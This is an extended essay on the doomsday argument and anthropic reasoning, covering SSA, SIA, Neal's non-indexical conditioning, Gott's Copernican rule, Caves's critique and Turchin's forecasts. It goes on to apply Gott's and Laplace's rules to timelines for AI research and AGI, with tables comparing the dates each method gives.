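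Many critics think the argument fails because it accounts for your position in history but not for the fact that you exist. If you also accept SIA, you first multiply the probability of each total by that total, which cancels the later division. In Mogensen's example, SIA raises the odds in favour of 100 trillion people from 19 to 1 to 19,000 to 1, and your birth rank brings them back to 19 to 1. In the example with three futures, SIA raises the probability of expansion to 99.7 per cent, and your birth rank then returns each future to a third.

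The cancellation is exact, but Lacki points out that nobody starts out thinking a galactic civilisation is a hundred billion billion times as likely as extinction by 2100, then moves to even odds on learning what year it is. It would be better to have a reason for SIA beyond the fact that it avoids an unwelcome conclusion.

Some of its defenders suppose that the world's population is drawn at random from a stock of possible people, so that any particular possible person is more likely to be drawn if the population is larger. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, objects that this is hard to take seriously as an account of how the universe came to have people in it. Thomas also objects that, even if the account were true, you might be able to know that you exist without any evidence, in which case your existence could not be evidence for anything.

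### Known chances

Thomas reaches the same answer in a different way, starting from how people treat ordinary coins. The philosopher David Lewis proposed the Principal Principle, which is that if you know the objective chance of an event, you should normally believe in it to exactly that degree. The principle may not apply if you know too much, for example if you have already seen how the coin landed. Thomas asks how much you need to know about yourself before it does apply.

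Your evidence should single out exactly one person at one time in every world you still consider possible. Almost everyone is normally in this position. When you toss a coin, for example, you know who you are and roughly what time it is, and you assign heads a probability of one half.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that humanity dies out after 100 billion people and a 50 per cent chance that it lasts for 100 quadrillion, a million times as many. You learn that you are the 70 billionth. Each possible world contains exactly one person with that rank, so your evidence identifies you uniquely in both, and you should give each world a probability of one half. This means that before you learned your rank, you should have been a million times more confident in the larger world. Thomas accepts this, on the grounds that having no idea which human in all of history you are is so bizarre that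 we shouldn't expect our intuitions about it to be reliable.

A future coin toss shows the appeal of this approach. Suppose you know that someone will toss a fair coin tomorrow. If it lands tails, humanity dies out at once, and if it lands heads, a thousand times as many people will live in total. SSA with all humans as the reference class makes you 99.9 per cent sure that the coin will land tails, although it is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. Thomas's principle gives a probability of one half. Leslie apparently found such cases troubling, because he thought that the doomsday argument was much weaker if the future is not yet determined. Bostrom and Lacki both reject that concession. They think that the reasoning should apply to undetermined events as well if it is valid at all.

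However, Thomas's principle applies only to beliefs about outcomes whose chances you know. Nobody knows the chance that AI will lead to expansion rather than extinction, and the probability of a third for each future was only an opinion. The principle doesn't rule out that your birth rank is evidence about what the chances are, so it defeats the doomsday argument more decisively in the coin case than in the real one.

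### Counting all your evidence

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, starts from a rule that most people already accept, which is to use all the evidence you have. That evidence can include all your memories, even the name of your kindergarten teacher, because irrelevant details will not change the answer. Neal leaves out only the fact that these memories are *yours*, so your evidence is that someone somewhere has exactly this set of memories.

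Those memories include your birth rank. The chance that the 118 billionth human would have your exact memories was tiny, but it is the same whether 200 billion or 200 trillion people will live, because later people don't affect it. So every total large enough to include you keeps its original share of the probability. Neal needs neither a reference class nor the assumption that your existence is evidence for a larger population.

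Brewer and colleagues use as evidence both that a person exactly like Alice exists and that she is the one selected from everybody, a fact that Neal leaves out. The probability that she exists does not depend on N, as long as N is large enough. But the probability of selecting her is 1/N, and this factor brings back the doomsday argument and accounts for the whole disagreement with Neal.

Neal gives several cases meant to show that the factor does not belong there. In one, you are alone on South Georgia Island when astronomers find that an asteroid will soon strike the opposite side of the Earth. The shock wave will reach you last, so you will be the last human to die. The same reasoning, run backwards, implies you should suspect that far fewer people lived in the past than historians believe, and perhaps that somebody faked the population figures.

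In another case, you live in a Himalayan village of about 100 people. Visitors tell you that it is the highest permanent settlement in the world, but you can't make out whether they say the world has a few million people or a few billion. If the doomsday argument is valid, your "altitude rank" of about 100 multiplies the odds of the smaller population against the larger by a thousand.

Brewer and colleagues reply that the last survivor should count her position as evidence for a smaller past population. But she would know much more about the past than we know about the future, so this evidence would hardly affect her conclusion. As for people in unusual places, any statistical method will mislead the few users who draw an unlikely sample, and that does not make the method wrong.

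This is a fair defence of the method, but it understates the factor. Brewer and colleagues call it "relatively modest", which is true when comparing 200 billion people with 400 billion. But the factor rises to a thousand if the larger population is 200 trillion, and very few beliefs about the long-term effects of AI rest on evidence strong enough to outweigh it.

Neal's rule also has a problem, because it favours universes with a lot of life. Brewer and colleagues calculate that if Alice, alone in her cell, began with no idea even of the order of magnitude of the chance that life arises on a suitable planet, her own existence would make her 99.9 per cent sure that the chance is better than one in a thousand. Neal accepts such results when two theories differ in how densely observers fill the universe, but thinks no clear conclusion is possible when they differ in how large the universe is.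 So people who dislike SIA because of the Presumptuous Philosopher will not find Neal's rule much of an improvement.

### "I am here now"

Mogensen considers what you knew before you learned how many people had been born. You knew, trivially, that you were *here now*, in a spot that holds exactly one person whether the final total is large or small. Under SSA, even this is strong evidence for the smaller total, because a random person is a thousand times more likely to be the one in this spot if there are 100 billion people than if there are 100 trillion. Under SIA, you began with a thousandfold preference for the larger total, and this evidence cancels it.

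But then you look up your birth rank. If that produces another thousandfold shift towards the smaller total, there is nothing left to cancel it, and the doomsday argument is back. *Doomsday rings twice* contains a proof that it produces no shift at all:

1. If one piece of evidence entails another, then once you have the first, the second changes nothing. If you know that a witness described a mugger in a blue jumper, you learn nothing more from hearing that the witness described either a mugger in a blue jumper or a green elephant.
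2. Your spot can favour the smaller total only if somebody is in it when the smaller total is true. So you must live before all the people who will exist only if the larger total is true, and your birth rank must be lower than theirs.
3. Everyone has such a low rank if the smaller total is true, but only 0.1 per cent of people do if the larger one is. So the bare fact that your rank is low enough already favours the smaller total by a thousand to one.
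4. Your exact rank, 60 billion, also favours the smaller total by a thousand to one and no more. It therefore adds nothing to the fact that your rank is low enough, which you already had.

Knowing that you are here now thus screens off your birth rank. The proof assumes that you know you are here now before you learn your birth rank, which is surely true of everyone who has learned it. The order in which you receive evidence should not affect your final credences anyway, so the assumption only determines which piece of evidence we attribute the update to.

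This also shows how limited the result is. Someone who accepts SSA and rejects SIA will get the thousandfold shift from "I am here now", so she will be 98 per cent sure of the smaller total before she hears of birth ranks. The proof gives her no reason to change her mind, and she would have to accept SIA to return to 5 per cent.

The philosopher Darren Bradley defends the doomsday argument from roughly this direction. Whenever you know that your spot holds exactly one person on both hypotheses, Bradley argues, you are also in a position to know what the argument needs to know about your birth rank. Mogensen agrees but calls it a Pyrrhic victory, since it makes the birth rank itself redundant. (He goes on to build a different doomsday argument out of the importance of our own time, which the proof leaves untouched.)

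Thomas makes a similar point more simply. If whether the future is short or long depends on an event that has not happened yet, you already know you are not one of the people who come after it. Learning your exact birth rank should then change very little.

Bostrom says that to win over a doubter like Thomas, a believer in the argument would have to describe a situation in which he has all his actual evidence about germ warfare, asteroids and so on, but has no idea of his birth rank. Bostrom imagines a million intelligent species, so that nobody knows their rank among all observers. Even then, the doubter would know that he was about the 60 billionth *human*, and he could refuse to treat the other positions within his own species as equally likely.

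### Visitors and emeralds

Lacki named the Noonday Argument after a parable in which a student asks how many people are yet to be born. The teacher answers that Copernicus taught us not to put ourselves at the centre of things, so we can't be living in the middle of history. Since 109 billion people have been born so far, the teacher concludes, we can be 95 per cent confident that the number still to come is not between 98 and 119 billion, and there may be countless trillions or none.

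This is a joke, but the statistics are as good as those behind the claim that we are unlikely to be very near the beginning or end of history. Whichever point in history you pick, a random person probably doesn't live close to it. Lacki concludes that Leslie's version really depends on the factor of 1/N, which penalises large populations whatever your position in them, rather than on its being strange to be early.

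Lacki also argues that the same penalty leads to solipsism, the belief that you are the only conscious being. Suppose you initially give solipsism a probability of one in a billion. The chance of being you in particular is 1 if solipsism is true, but one in 100 billion if about 100 billion other people have been conscious. Updating on the fact that you are you then makes you 99 per cent sure that nobody else is conscious.

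This objection is weaker than it looks because, as Lacki points out, a solipsist should also say which of the 100 billion apparent people is real. Dividing the prior probability of solipsism among all of them removes its advantage. The same answer does not work for birth ranks, because there can't be a 118 billionth human without all the earlier ones.

Doomsday reasoning can work for an outsider. Suppose an alien sets out to find the nearest technological civilisation, however long it takes, and arrives at a random moment in that civilisation's history. If the civilisation is young, the alien has good evidence that such civilisations don't last, because a random visit to a long history would probably have come later. But if the alien instead visits one particular planet at a random time and might have found it empty, then finding anyone there is evidence that civilisations last, and this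 cancels the evidence from the civilisation's youth.

Lacki points out that your memories and personality are products of the period you grew up in, so a person with your memories could only have been born around now, not at a random time in the civilisation's history. Whether that history is short or long, it contains someone like you at your birth rank, so finding yourself there does not favour either theory.

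Lacki builds this into a general framework in which facts about who and where you are cannot directly change your beliefs about what the world contains. The framework is unfinished. In some cases it still favours larger populations for no good reason, and Lacki admits that one of its central rules has no clear justification except that it gives the right answers.

Leslie used a thought experiment to answer people who say that they could not have been born in the distant future. An experimenter plans to give emeralds to three people in one century, and to 5,000 people in a later century when everyone from the first is dead. You have an emerald but don't know which of the two centuries you live in. Leslie argues that you should bet on the later one, at odds of 5,000 to 3. He thinks it would be silly to refuse on the grounds that, if this is the earlier century, the other 5,000 people do not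 exist yet.

Leslie is right about the bet. But in the emerald story, both groups are certain to exist, and you only want to know which one you are in. In the doomsday argument, you already know which century you are in and want to know whether the larger group will ever exist. Lacki adds that if the story supports any broader principle, it may well be SIA, since you are more likely to find yourself with an emerald where there are more emeralds.

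The argument's defenders also point out that it gives most people the right answer. If everyone who ever lives bets that the total number of humans will be less than 20 times their own birth rank, 95 per cent of them will win, however large the total is. Lacki grants this but says that we want to know whether the argument works for *us*. The 118 billionth person wins the bet only if history is short. Each possible history has exactly one such person, so the chance of winning at that rank equals the chance that history is short. The high success rate among people in general does not affect that chance.

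Neal describes a case in which even SSA produces no doomsday shift. Suppose there are many intelligent species, and you know that half of them end after 200 billion births and half after 200 trillion. As a random observer, you are a thousand times more likely to belong to a long-lived species, but a thousand times less likely to have any particular early rank within it. The two effects cancel, so your low birth rank is no evidence about which kind of species you belong to. The doomsday shift returns only if you are unsure of the mix, for instance if you think that either nearly all species end early or nearly all last. If someone relies on SSA and includes aliens in the reference class, her estimate of AI's effect on humanity's future therefore depends partly on how much she knows about aliens.

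### What the argument would have told earlier generations

The LessWrong post that gives the figure of 118 billion births also calculates what people at various points in history would have predicted using the doomsday argument. It uses a simple form of the argument with no estimate of particular risks. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (Benetréau-Dupin, 2018) sets out the mathematics. If you start by treating every order of magnitude for the total number of births as equally likely, then once you learn your birth rank, the probability that the total exceeds a given multiple of your rank is one divided by that multiple. The total therefore has an even chance of being less than twice your rank and a 95 per cent chance of being less than 20 times your rank. To get a date, you divide the births still to come by the number of births each year.

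| Year | Births so far | Births per year | Even chance of the end by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 BC | 25 billion | 8.6 million | 219 BC |
| AD 180 | 58.3 billion | 19.2 million | 3210 |
| 1200 | 81.6 billion | 27 million | 4220 |
| 1965 | 60 billion (Leslie's figure) | 120 million, growing 2% a year | 2085 |
| 2005 | 114 billion | 137 million | 2835 |
| Today | 118 billion | 132 million | 2919 |

The author judges each date by whether a person at the time would have found it reasonable. A Mesopotamian farmer who had heard about the Flood and the recent fall of Ur might well have accepted that the world had another 1,800 years. A Chinese farmer in AD 180 would have expected the age to end eventually, though probably as part of a cycle. Many Christians in 1200 would have thought 4220 far too late for the world to end. The author concludes that the argument mostly points to a long future and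 that its dates are sensible.

But a plausible date may still be worthless as a forecast. Only one of these dates has passed, and humanity survived it. That date also seems to depend on the growth in births that came afterwards. At the birth rate of 2000 BC, the farmer's calculation would have given about AD 900, which has also passed. This doesn't refute the method, because a forecast made at even odds should fail half the time, but it doesn't support it either. All the forecasts are about the same event, and only people who live before that event can check them, so everyone who checks will find that humanity has outlived some of the predicted dates. The method does worst for the earliest people. By this reasoning, the tenth human ever born should have been 95 per cent sure that there would never be more than 200 humans.

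The dates also depend heavily on the assumed number of births. In 1965 births were growing by 2 per cent a year, and the author assumes that this growth continues. If births had stayed at 120 million a year, the date for that row would have been 2465 instead of 2085. In the 1960s the argument would have caused fear because of the population explosion, which people could read about in the newspapers.

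Benétreau-Dupin argues that even a prior spread evenly over orders of magnitude lets someone who knows nothing about the total number of humans predict it confidently. He would replace that single prior with a family of priors that fall off at different rates. His objection resembles Weatherson's objection to giving Dr. Evil precise odds.

Applied to the present day, the method gives an 8 per cent chance that humanity ends by 2100. The post compares this with the 6 per cent chance of extinction that experts gave in a 2022 forecasting tournament, but notes that the doomsday argument had some influence on the experts. A commenter prefers a reference class of people who think about anthropic reasoning, and dates the first of them to about 1970. Under the same rule, this class has an even chance of ending by 2082, more than 800 years earlier than the date for all humans. As the author replies,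 the class could also end because people lose interest in the subject.

Another commenter imagines an alien in the Andromeda galaxy who knows only Earth's population, its life expectancy and the number of people born so far. The calculation is correct for this alien. But the alien would expect the answer to change a great deal with the next piece of news, such as the invention of nuclear weapons or antibiotics, or the moon landing, all of which people on Earth already know about.

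## Gott's rule applied to the age of AI research

Richard Gott's version of the doomsday argument needs only one input, the time something has lasted so far, and doesn't use birth ranks or a list of possible futures. Gott published the rule in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (*Nature*, 1993) and used it to estimate that our species will last between 0.2 and 8 million years in total. AI research has an age too, so one could use the rule to estimate how much longer the research will take.

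### The Berlin Wall

Gott thought of the rule in 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall on a summer holiday. The wall was eight years old. In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) recalls that he had no special knowledge of East–West relations. But he hadn't come to see anyone put the wall up or pull it down, so he assumed his visit fell at a random moment in its existence.

That gave him a 50 per cent chance of being in the middle half of the wall's life. At the start of that period, a quarter of its life has passed and three quarters remain, so the future is three times as long as the past. At the end, the future is a third as long as the past. Gott told a friend that the wall had a 50 per cent chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later.

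To get the general rule, let x be the fraction of a thing's life that has already passed, and suppose that x is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The future is (1 − x)/x times as long as the past. This is less than k whenever x is greater than 1/(1 + k), so

P(future < k × past) = 1 − 1/(1 + k) = k/(1 + k)

If k is 1, the probability is 1/2, so anything you come across has an even chance of ending before it doubles its present age. If k is 19, the probability is 95 per cent. Gott usually gives a range instead, with a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end, which puts the future at between 1/39 and 39 times the length of the past. The formula is the same as for birth ranks, with years in place of people.

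### Turchin's two forecasts

Alexey Turchin, who writes about global catastrophes, applied the rule to AI in 2015 in *Using the Copernican mediocrity principle to estimate the timing of AI arrival*. He dated the start of AI research to 1950, so the field was 65 years old. The rule gives a 50 per cent chance of AI within another 65 years, or by 2080, and a 95 per cent chance within 1,235 years, which is 19 times 65. Turchin wrote 1,300, which is 20 times 65 and so includes the 65 years already passed. He admitted that the result was rather vague.

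Turchin then measured the field by its output instead of its age, for the same reason that people use birth ranks in the doomsday argument. He estimated from publication counts that AI research was doubling every five to ten years, and he chose five because of the recent boom in neural networks. At that rate, the next five years would produce as much research as all previous years combined.

The total amount of research has an even chance of ending up less than twice what it was in 2015, and a 95 per cent chance of ending up less than 20 times as large. With a doubling every five years, it would reach twice the 2015 amount in 2020. Reaching 20 times that amount would take about 4.3 doublings, or nearly 22 years, which gives about 2037. Turchin rounded the period to 15 to 20 years and said that AI would almost certainly exist by 2035.

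He noted that the result agreed with the forecasts of well-known futurists, such as Ray Kurzweil's forecast of 2029. But with a doubling time of ten years, the other end of his range, the dates would have been 2025 and 2058.

### The same rule in December 2026

By Turchin's count, AI research is now 76 years old, so the rule gives an even chance of AI by 2102. In 2015 the date was 2080. The forecast is now 22 years later despite eleven years of rapid progress, because the rule uses only the field's age, and each year without AI lengthens the expected wait.

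Turchin's five-year doubling time may now be too long for research output. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that the number of papers accepted each year at ICLR, one of the main AI conferences, grew about nineteenfold between 2017 and 2025, which works out to a doubling every 1.9 years. ICLR is only one conference, though, and some of its growth may come from papers that researchers would once have published elsewhere.

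You could also measure the field by the computing power it uses. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates updated in November 2026, the computing power used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. The table applies Gott's rule to each measure, assuming its running total grows at the same rate.

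| Measure of AI research | Doubling time | Even chance of AI by | 95% chance by | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years since 1950 | – | 2102 | 3470 | 1.3% |
| Research output, at Turchin's rate | 5 years | Late 2031 | Mid-2048 | 13% |
| Research output, at ICLR's rate | 1.9 years | Late 2028 | Early 2035 | 31% |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 9 months | September 2027 | Early 2030 | 60% |
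| Computing power used in training | 5.2 months | May 2027 | October 2028 | 80% |

The answers conflict because spreading probability evenly over years spreads it very unevenly over papers or computation, just as with the sides and volumes of the cubes. Suppose that AI arrives at the end of 2036 and that training compute keeps growing fivefold a year until then. We are now 88 per cent of the way there in years, which is unremarkable, but only about one ten-millionth of the way there in computation, which is almost impossible under Gott's rule.

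The rule doesn't specify which measure to use, and the choice makes more difference than almost any other disagreement about AI timelines. If you count years, the rule gives a 24 per cent chance of AI by 2050, lower than the roughly 40 per cent implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. If you count training compute, it gives about 80 per cent by the end of 2027, higher than the 35 to 65 per cent that Lifland and colleagues give for AI that matches top experts.

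Computation drives progress in AI, which is a sensible reason to count it. But that reason comes from evidence about how AI works, and someone who has that evidence can use it to forecast directly. The reason also doesn't show that we are at a random point in the total computation.

Oddly, forecasts based on the exponential measures also don't depend on how much research has already been done. They always give an even chance of AI by the time the measure next doubles. Applied to training compute at the start of 2021, the rule would have given a 95 per cent chance of AI by November 2022. Turchin's publication figures show AI research at least doubling every five years from 1965 to 1995, so someone applying the rule to them in 1970 would have been 95 per cent sure of AI by about 1992.

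A defender could reply that most research happens in the last few doublings, so the forecast will be right for most papers ever written. This is also the defence for birth ranks, and it has the same weakness here. A forecaster wants to know whether the rule works now, and already knows a great deal about the present.

### Why it matters that you know the age

The physicist Carlton Caves read about Gott's rule in *The New Yorker* and set out to find the mistake. His paper *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) starts with cases where the rule is plainly wrong. In one, you knock on the wrong door and find a woman celebrating her 50th birthday. Gott's rule gives her an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150.

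In another case, terrorists lock you in a room and tell you poison gas will fill it 30 minutes after a timer starts. You wake up and see that the timer has been running for 20 minutes. You know you have exactly ten minutes left, but the rule gives you a two-thirds chance of having at least ten minutes and a good chance of having hours.

Caves agrees with Gott about one situation. If you come across a wall and have no idea how old it is, you should think you are as likely to be in the first half of its life as in the second, whatever you believe about how long walls last. But this doesn't let you predict how much longer the wall will stand, because Gott's rule multiplies the wall's age, which you don't know.

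Once you learn the age, Caves argues, the assumption that you arrived at a random moment no longer helps. Let w(T) be the probability you gave to a total lifetime T before you saw anything. Then:

1. You find the wall standing. A random moment is more likely to fall within a long life than a short one, so you multiply w(T) by T.
2. You learn the wall's age. If its total lifetime is T, its age was equally likely to be anything up to T, so the probability of any particular age is proportional to 1/T, and you divide by T.
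3. The two factors cancel. You are left with w(T), except that you can rule out lifetimes shorter than the present age.

SIA produces the same cancellation in the doomsday argument, but the cancellation is easier to accept here because nobody disputes that a visitor to Berlin could have arrived before the wall went up or after it came down.

The argument allows Gott's predictions to be right in some cases. Caves (2008) explains in *Predicting future duration from present age* that you get exactly Gott's numbers if w(T), your initial probability density for the total duration T, is proportional to 1/T². That starting point is appropriate only if you can't identify any timescale on which the thing is likely to end. If you can, that knowledge overrides the rule, as it does for the woman at the party, who has a human lifespan, and the poison gas, which has a 30-minute timer.

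Under the 1/T² assumption, the chance that something ends in the coming year is roughly one divided by its age in years. For AI research that is about 1 in 76, and it falls every year. Anyone who applies the rule using years therefore assumes that AI becomes less likely to arrive in any given year as the field gets older. Few people who have followed the last decade of AI would start with that assumption.

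Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, defends his use of a prior proportional to 1/T, where T is the total duration. Multiplying it by the likelihood of the observed age, which is also proportional to 1/T, gives the same answer as his rule. He says he chose this prior because he doesn't know the timescale, not because he believes there isn't one. He also doesn't think that correcting for having found the thing in progress changes the answer when you are this ignorant. But he agrees that statistics on similar things can give narrower predictions, and he recommends the rule mainly for things like the human species, for which we have no such statistics.

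So the two of them disagree more about why the rule works than about how to use it. The philosophers Kierland and Monton (2005), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, find faults in Gott's argument but defend its central idea, that things that have lasted longer will often go on for longer. Gott likes their example of an astronaut on a planet of geysers, each with a clock showing how long it has been erupting. Knowing nothing else, she should expect a geyser that has been erupting for ten years to outlast one that started ten minutes ago.

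In *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, Monton and Roush (2001) argued that Gott's reasoning refutes itself, but in 2005 Monton added a note saying that the reasoning was mostly right "in the absence of other information".

That condition is reasonable for the geysers, but AI research clearly does not meet it. A forecaster can look up how fast computing power is growing, how long a task the latest models can complete, and how long a gigawatt-scale data centre takes to build (about two years). None of these facts determines when AI will arrive, but each is better evidence than the number of years since 1950.

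### The bet on old dogs

In late 1999 Caves asked everyone in his physics department about their dogs and put a notarised list of 24 dogs in his personnel file. For each of the six dogs that were more than ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour.

By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of doubling its age. Gott would win $2,000 for each dog that did and lose $1,000 for each that didn't, so he could expect to gain $3,000 on average from the six bets, with only an 11 per cent chance of losing money overall. He turned the offer down, saying "I don't do bets" (*Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet*, Physics World, 2000). When Caves checked with the owners in 2008, all six dogs had died before doubling their age, so Caves would have won $6,000.

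Gott objected that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition. He meant his rule for a random dog, or for all 24 together, and he expected his 95 per cent ranges to be right for at least 22 of them. Turchin makes the same objection in *A Meta-Doomsday Argument*, comparing the bet to trying to refute the average temperature of the air by finding one unusually fast molecule.

They are right that Caves picked his dogs carefully, but this supports his argument more than theirs. If the rule doesn't apply to a dog once you know it is old for a dog, it doesn't apply to most things whose age you know, because you usually have some idea of how long such things last. Gott made predictions about particular plays, governments and companies, and about himself at age 46. The forecast for AI is also about one particular thing, which Turchin picked because it interested him.

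### What Turchin doubted

Turchin listed several problems with his own forecast. It assumed that AI is possible and that research would keep growing exponentially. He also worried that big projects tend to take longer than expected. Finally, he was not an AI researcher, so he could hardly treat himself as a random member of the field.

His most important doubt was that he had not come upon AI research at a random moment. Gott similarly says you can't use the rule at a friend's wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because you are there to see it begin. People often ask when AI will arrive after a burst of progress has made the news, so their timing isn't random either.

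In *A Meta-Doomsday Argument*, Turchin suggests correcting Gott's rule for growth in the number of observers. If more tourists visited the Berlin Wall every year, a random tourist would probably see it late in its life, so Gott should have expected it to fall sooner. Far more people ask about AI timelines now than in 1970, so the same correction would make the predicted date earlier. But the correction relies on yet another measure, the number of people who ask about AI timelines, and that number could keep growing for decades or fall next year.

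The estimate also depends on when the period began. Turchin considered counting from about 2000, when he supposed that computers had become powerful enough for AI. In 2015 that gave an even chance of AI by 2030, and the same calculation today gives 2052. He pointed out that choosing this start date is circular, because nobody knows how much computing power AI needs until somebody builds it.

Another problem is that Gott's rule estimates when something will end, and AI research could end without producing AI. One commenter on the 2015 post therefore suggested that Turchin should have predicted only that the exponential growth of human AI research would stop by 2035. Growth might stop because the research succeeded, someone showed that AI was impossible, people lost interest, or the money ran out. Turchin seems to have agreed, and added that humanity might go extinct first.

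Another commenter asked whether the rule gives a date for a working EmDrive, a proposed engine that would produce thrust without expelling anything. Counting from the first work on it, the rule would give a 75 per cent chance by 2057. Turchin replied that the method applies only to a clear effort to build something physically possible. That restriction is fair, but it means that you need to know from other evidence that AI is possible and that researchers won't give up.

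### Plays, presidents and baseball

Gott tested his rule on the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows running on the day his *Nature* article came out. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within his 95 per cent ranges. He also tested it on the 313 world leaders in power that day. The rule was right for 295 and wrong for 17, a success rate of 94.6 per cent, with one case still undecided.

The result for the leaders is impressively close to 95 per cent. But the top of each range is 1,521 times as high as the bottom, so most of the predictions were very easy to get right. The musical *Cats* had been running for 3,885 days, and the rule gave it between 100 more days and 415 more years. Caves points out that anyone could have written down a range that wide. It is more revealing that the rule gave *Cats* an even chance of lasting more than another ten years or so, and a one-in-20 chance of lasting two more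 centuries. (It closed after about seven years.)

The tests do show that if you collect many things without regard to their age, about 95 per cent of them will be in the middle 95 per cent of their lives. Caves considers this trivial. Half the crowd at a baseball game are likewise in the first half of their lives, but nobody there can learn from this how long the person in the next seat will live.

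Gott's predictions for Bill Clinton's presidency show how much ordinary information adds. Clinton had been president for 127 days, so by the rule he would serve another 3 to 4,953. Gott then used the constitutional limit on presidents' terms and the records of earlier presidents to calculate a second range of 226 to 2,796 more days. Clinton left office 2,795 days later. Both ranges included the actual figure, but anyone who had the second would have no use for the first. AI research has no legally fixed end date, but plenty of other information could narrow the range.

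Still, age can be informative. Gott cites the political scientists Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle, who studied 2,256 leaders and found that a leader's time in power so far was the best predictor of how much longer he would stay. But they learned this from the careers of past leaders, and we don't have records of thousands of earlier attempts to build AI.

Most of Gott's examples are about how long something will survive, whereas people who forecast AI are waiting for something to arrive. Caves gives an example closer to AI forecasting. In 2008 the Chicago Cubs had not won baseball's World Series since 1908, so by Gott's rule they had an even chance of going another 99 years without a title. If all 30 clubs had the same chance each year, the probability of that happening would be only 3.5 per cent. The Cubs won in 2016. One title doesn't prove much, but knowing the number of clubs gave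 a forecaster a better starting point than knowing only the length of the wait.

### Can you treat yourself as a random sample?

Turchin returned to the subject in April 2024 with a LessWrong post, *Experimental testing*, in which he used facts about himself to estimate quantities he already knew. In each case he doubled his own figure:

| Fact about Turchin | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
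| His clock showed 15:14 | 30 hours in a day | 24 |
| He was born in September, the ninth month | 18 months in a year | 12 |
| He was born 6,190 km from the equator | 12,380 km from equator to pole | 10,000 km |
| He was 50 years old | Life expectancy of 100 | 70 to 80, by his figures |

Turchin concluded that you can get useful information by treating yourself as a random sample, at least about the order of magnitude. He left open whether this supports the doomsday argument.

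Other people got less accurate results. A reader who tried the first test at one in the morning estimated that a day lasts two hours. The same reader, who lives in Hamburg at a longitude of about 10 degrees, estimated that the world is 20 degrees around instead of 360.

As a control, another reader had a website pick a random word, got "mosaic", and doubled its letter count of six to estimate the number of months in a year. The result, 12, was exactly right and better than the estimate from Turchin's birth month, even though word length has nothing to do with the calendar. Turchin objected that the choice wasn't random, because everyone knows words usually have between one and ten letters. But the reader's point was that any number of about the right size will pass a test like this, so passing it doesn't show that the number was a random sample of anything.

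Turchin also chose his questions knowing the answers, and didn't say in advance what would count as a failure. Another problem is that the estimate from his age rises as he gets older. When he did the calculation at 44, in *A Meta-Doomsday Argument*, he got a life expectancy of 88. Six years later he got 100, although human life expectancy had hardly changed. The forecast for AI moved from 2080 to 2102 for the same reason.

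Even if the tests had gone perfectly, they would provide little evidence about AI. People look at clocks at most hours of the day, and babies are born in every month, so we know why such samples are spread fairly evenly. We have no comparable reason to think that people who ask about AI timelines are spread evenly over the history of AI research. As another commenter noted, the tests also can't help us choose between SSA and SIA, because the number of hours in a day doesn't affect how many people exist.

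### Gwern's parody

The pseudonymous writer Gwern made fun of this way of reasoning in *The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument* (2025), which "predicts long AI timelines and that we can relax". Gwern counted 44 earlier mentions of the doomsday argument in the 16 years LessWrong had existed. By Gott's rule, there is an even chance of at least 44 more mentions, which at the same rate would take until 2041. The 95 per cent range runs from one more mention to 1,716 more, or from late 2025 to 2649.

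The arithmetic is correct, and the inputs are no more arbitrary than Turchin's. Using mentions of the doomsday argument to predict AI timelines requires assuming that people will stop mentioning it only when AI arrives. Turchin similarly has to assume that AI research will end only when AI arrives, but this assumption is easier to overlook because AI research sounds relevant to AI timelines.

Gwern then discovered that Turchin had already made a similar calculation in earnest. In 2018, Turchin counted 25 years since Gott's article and gave even odds that people who think about the doomsday argument would disappear by 2043. Gwern attributes the close agreement between 2041 and 2043 to "divine benevolence". People may simply lose interest in the argument. In the discussion under *Experimental testing*, Turchin mentions checking Google Scholar and finding that interest in it was already declining.

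## Forecasting from decades without AGI

Gott's rule assumes that the forecaster arrived at a random moment in the history of AI research. A much older rule, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for a question about sunrises, gives almost the same forecast without any reference to observers. It needs only a record of failures, and researchers have been trying to build AGI without success since a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956.

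Davidson worked out what this record implies in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He imagines someone who has been cut off from the world since 1956. Once a year, this person learns how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and that AGI does not exist yet. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

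### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and initially considered every value of that chance between 0 and 1 equally likely. After N sunrises, the probability of another is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is the fraction of successes you would get by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

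For AGI, let each calendar year be a trial. After n failures, the chance that the next year succeeds is 1/(n + 2). Counting 2026, there have been 70 failures, so the chance for 2027 is 1/72. The chance that all of the next ten years fail is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

which leaves a 12.3 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Gott's rule, applied to the same 70 years, gives 10/80, or 12.5 per cent.

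The two formulas are nearly identical. The chance of success in the next k years is k/(n + k + 1) under Laplace's rule and k/(n + k) under Gott's. The extra 1 stands for a single trial, so it matters less as the trials get shorter. If you count months instead of years, Laplace's rule gives 12.49 per cent.

Laplace's rule and Gott's method agree because they use nearly the same prior for how long the research will take. Under Laplace's rule, the chance in 1956 that AGI would arrive in year T of the research was 1/(T(T + 1)), so 1/2 for the first year, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. When T is large, this is almost exactly 1/T², the prior that Caves showed produces Gott's numbers.

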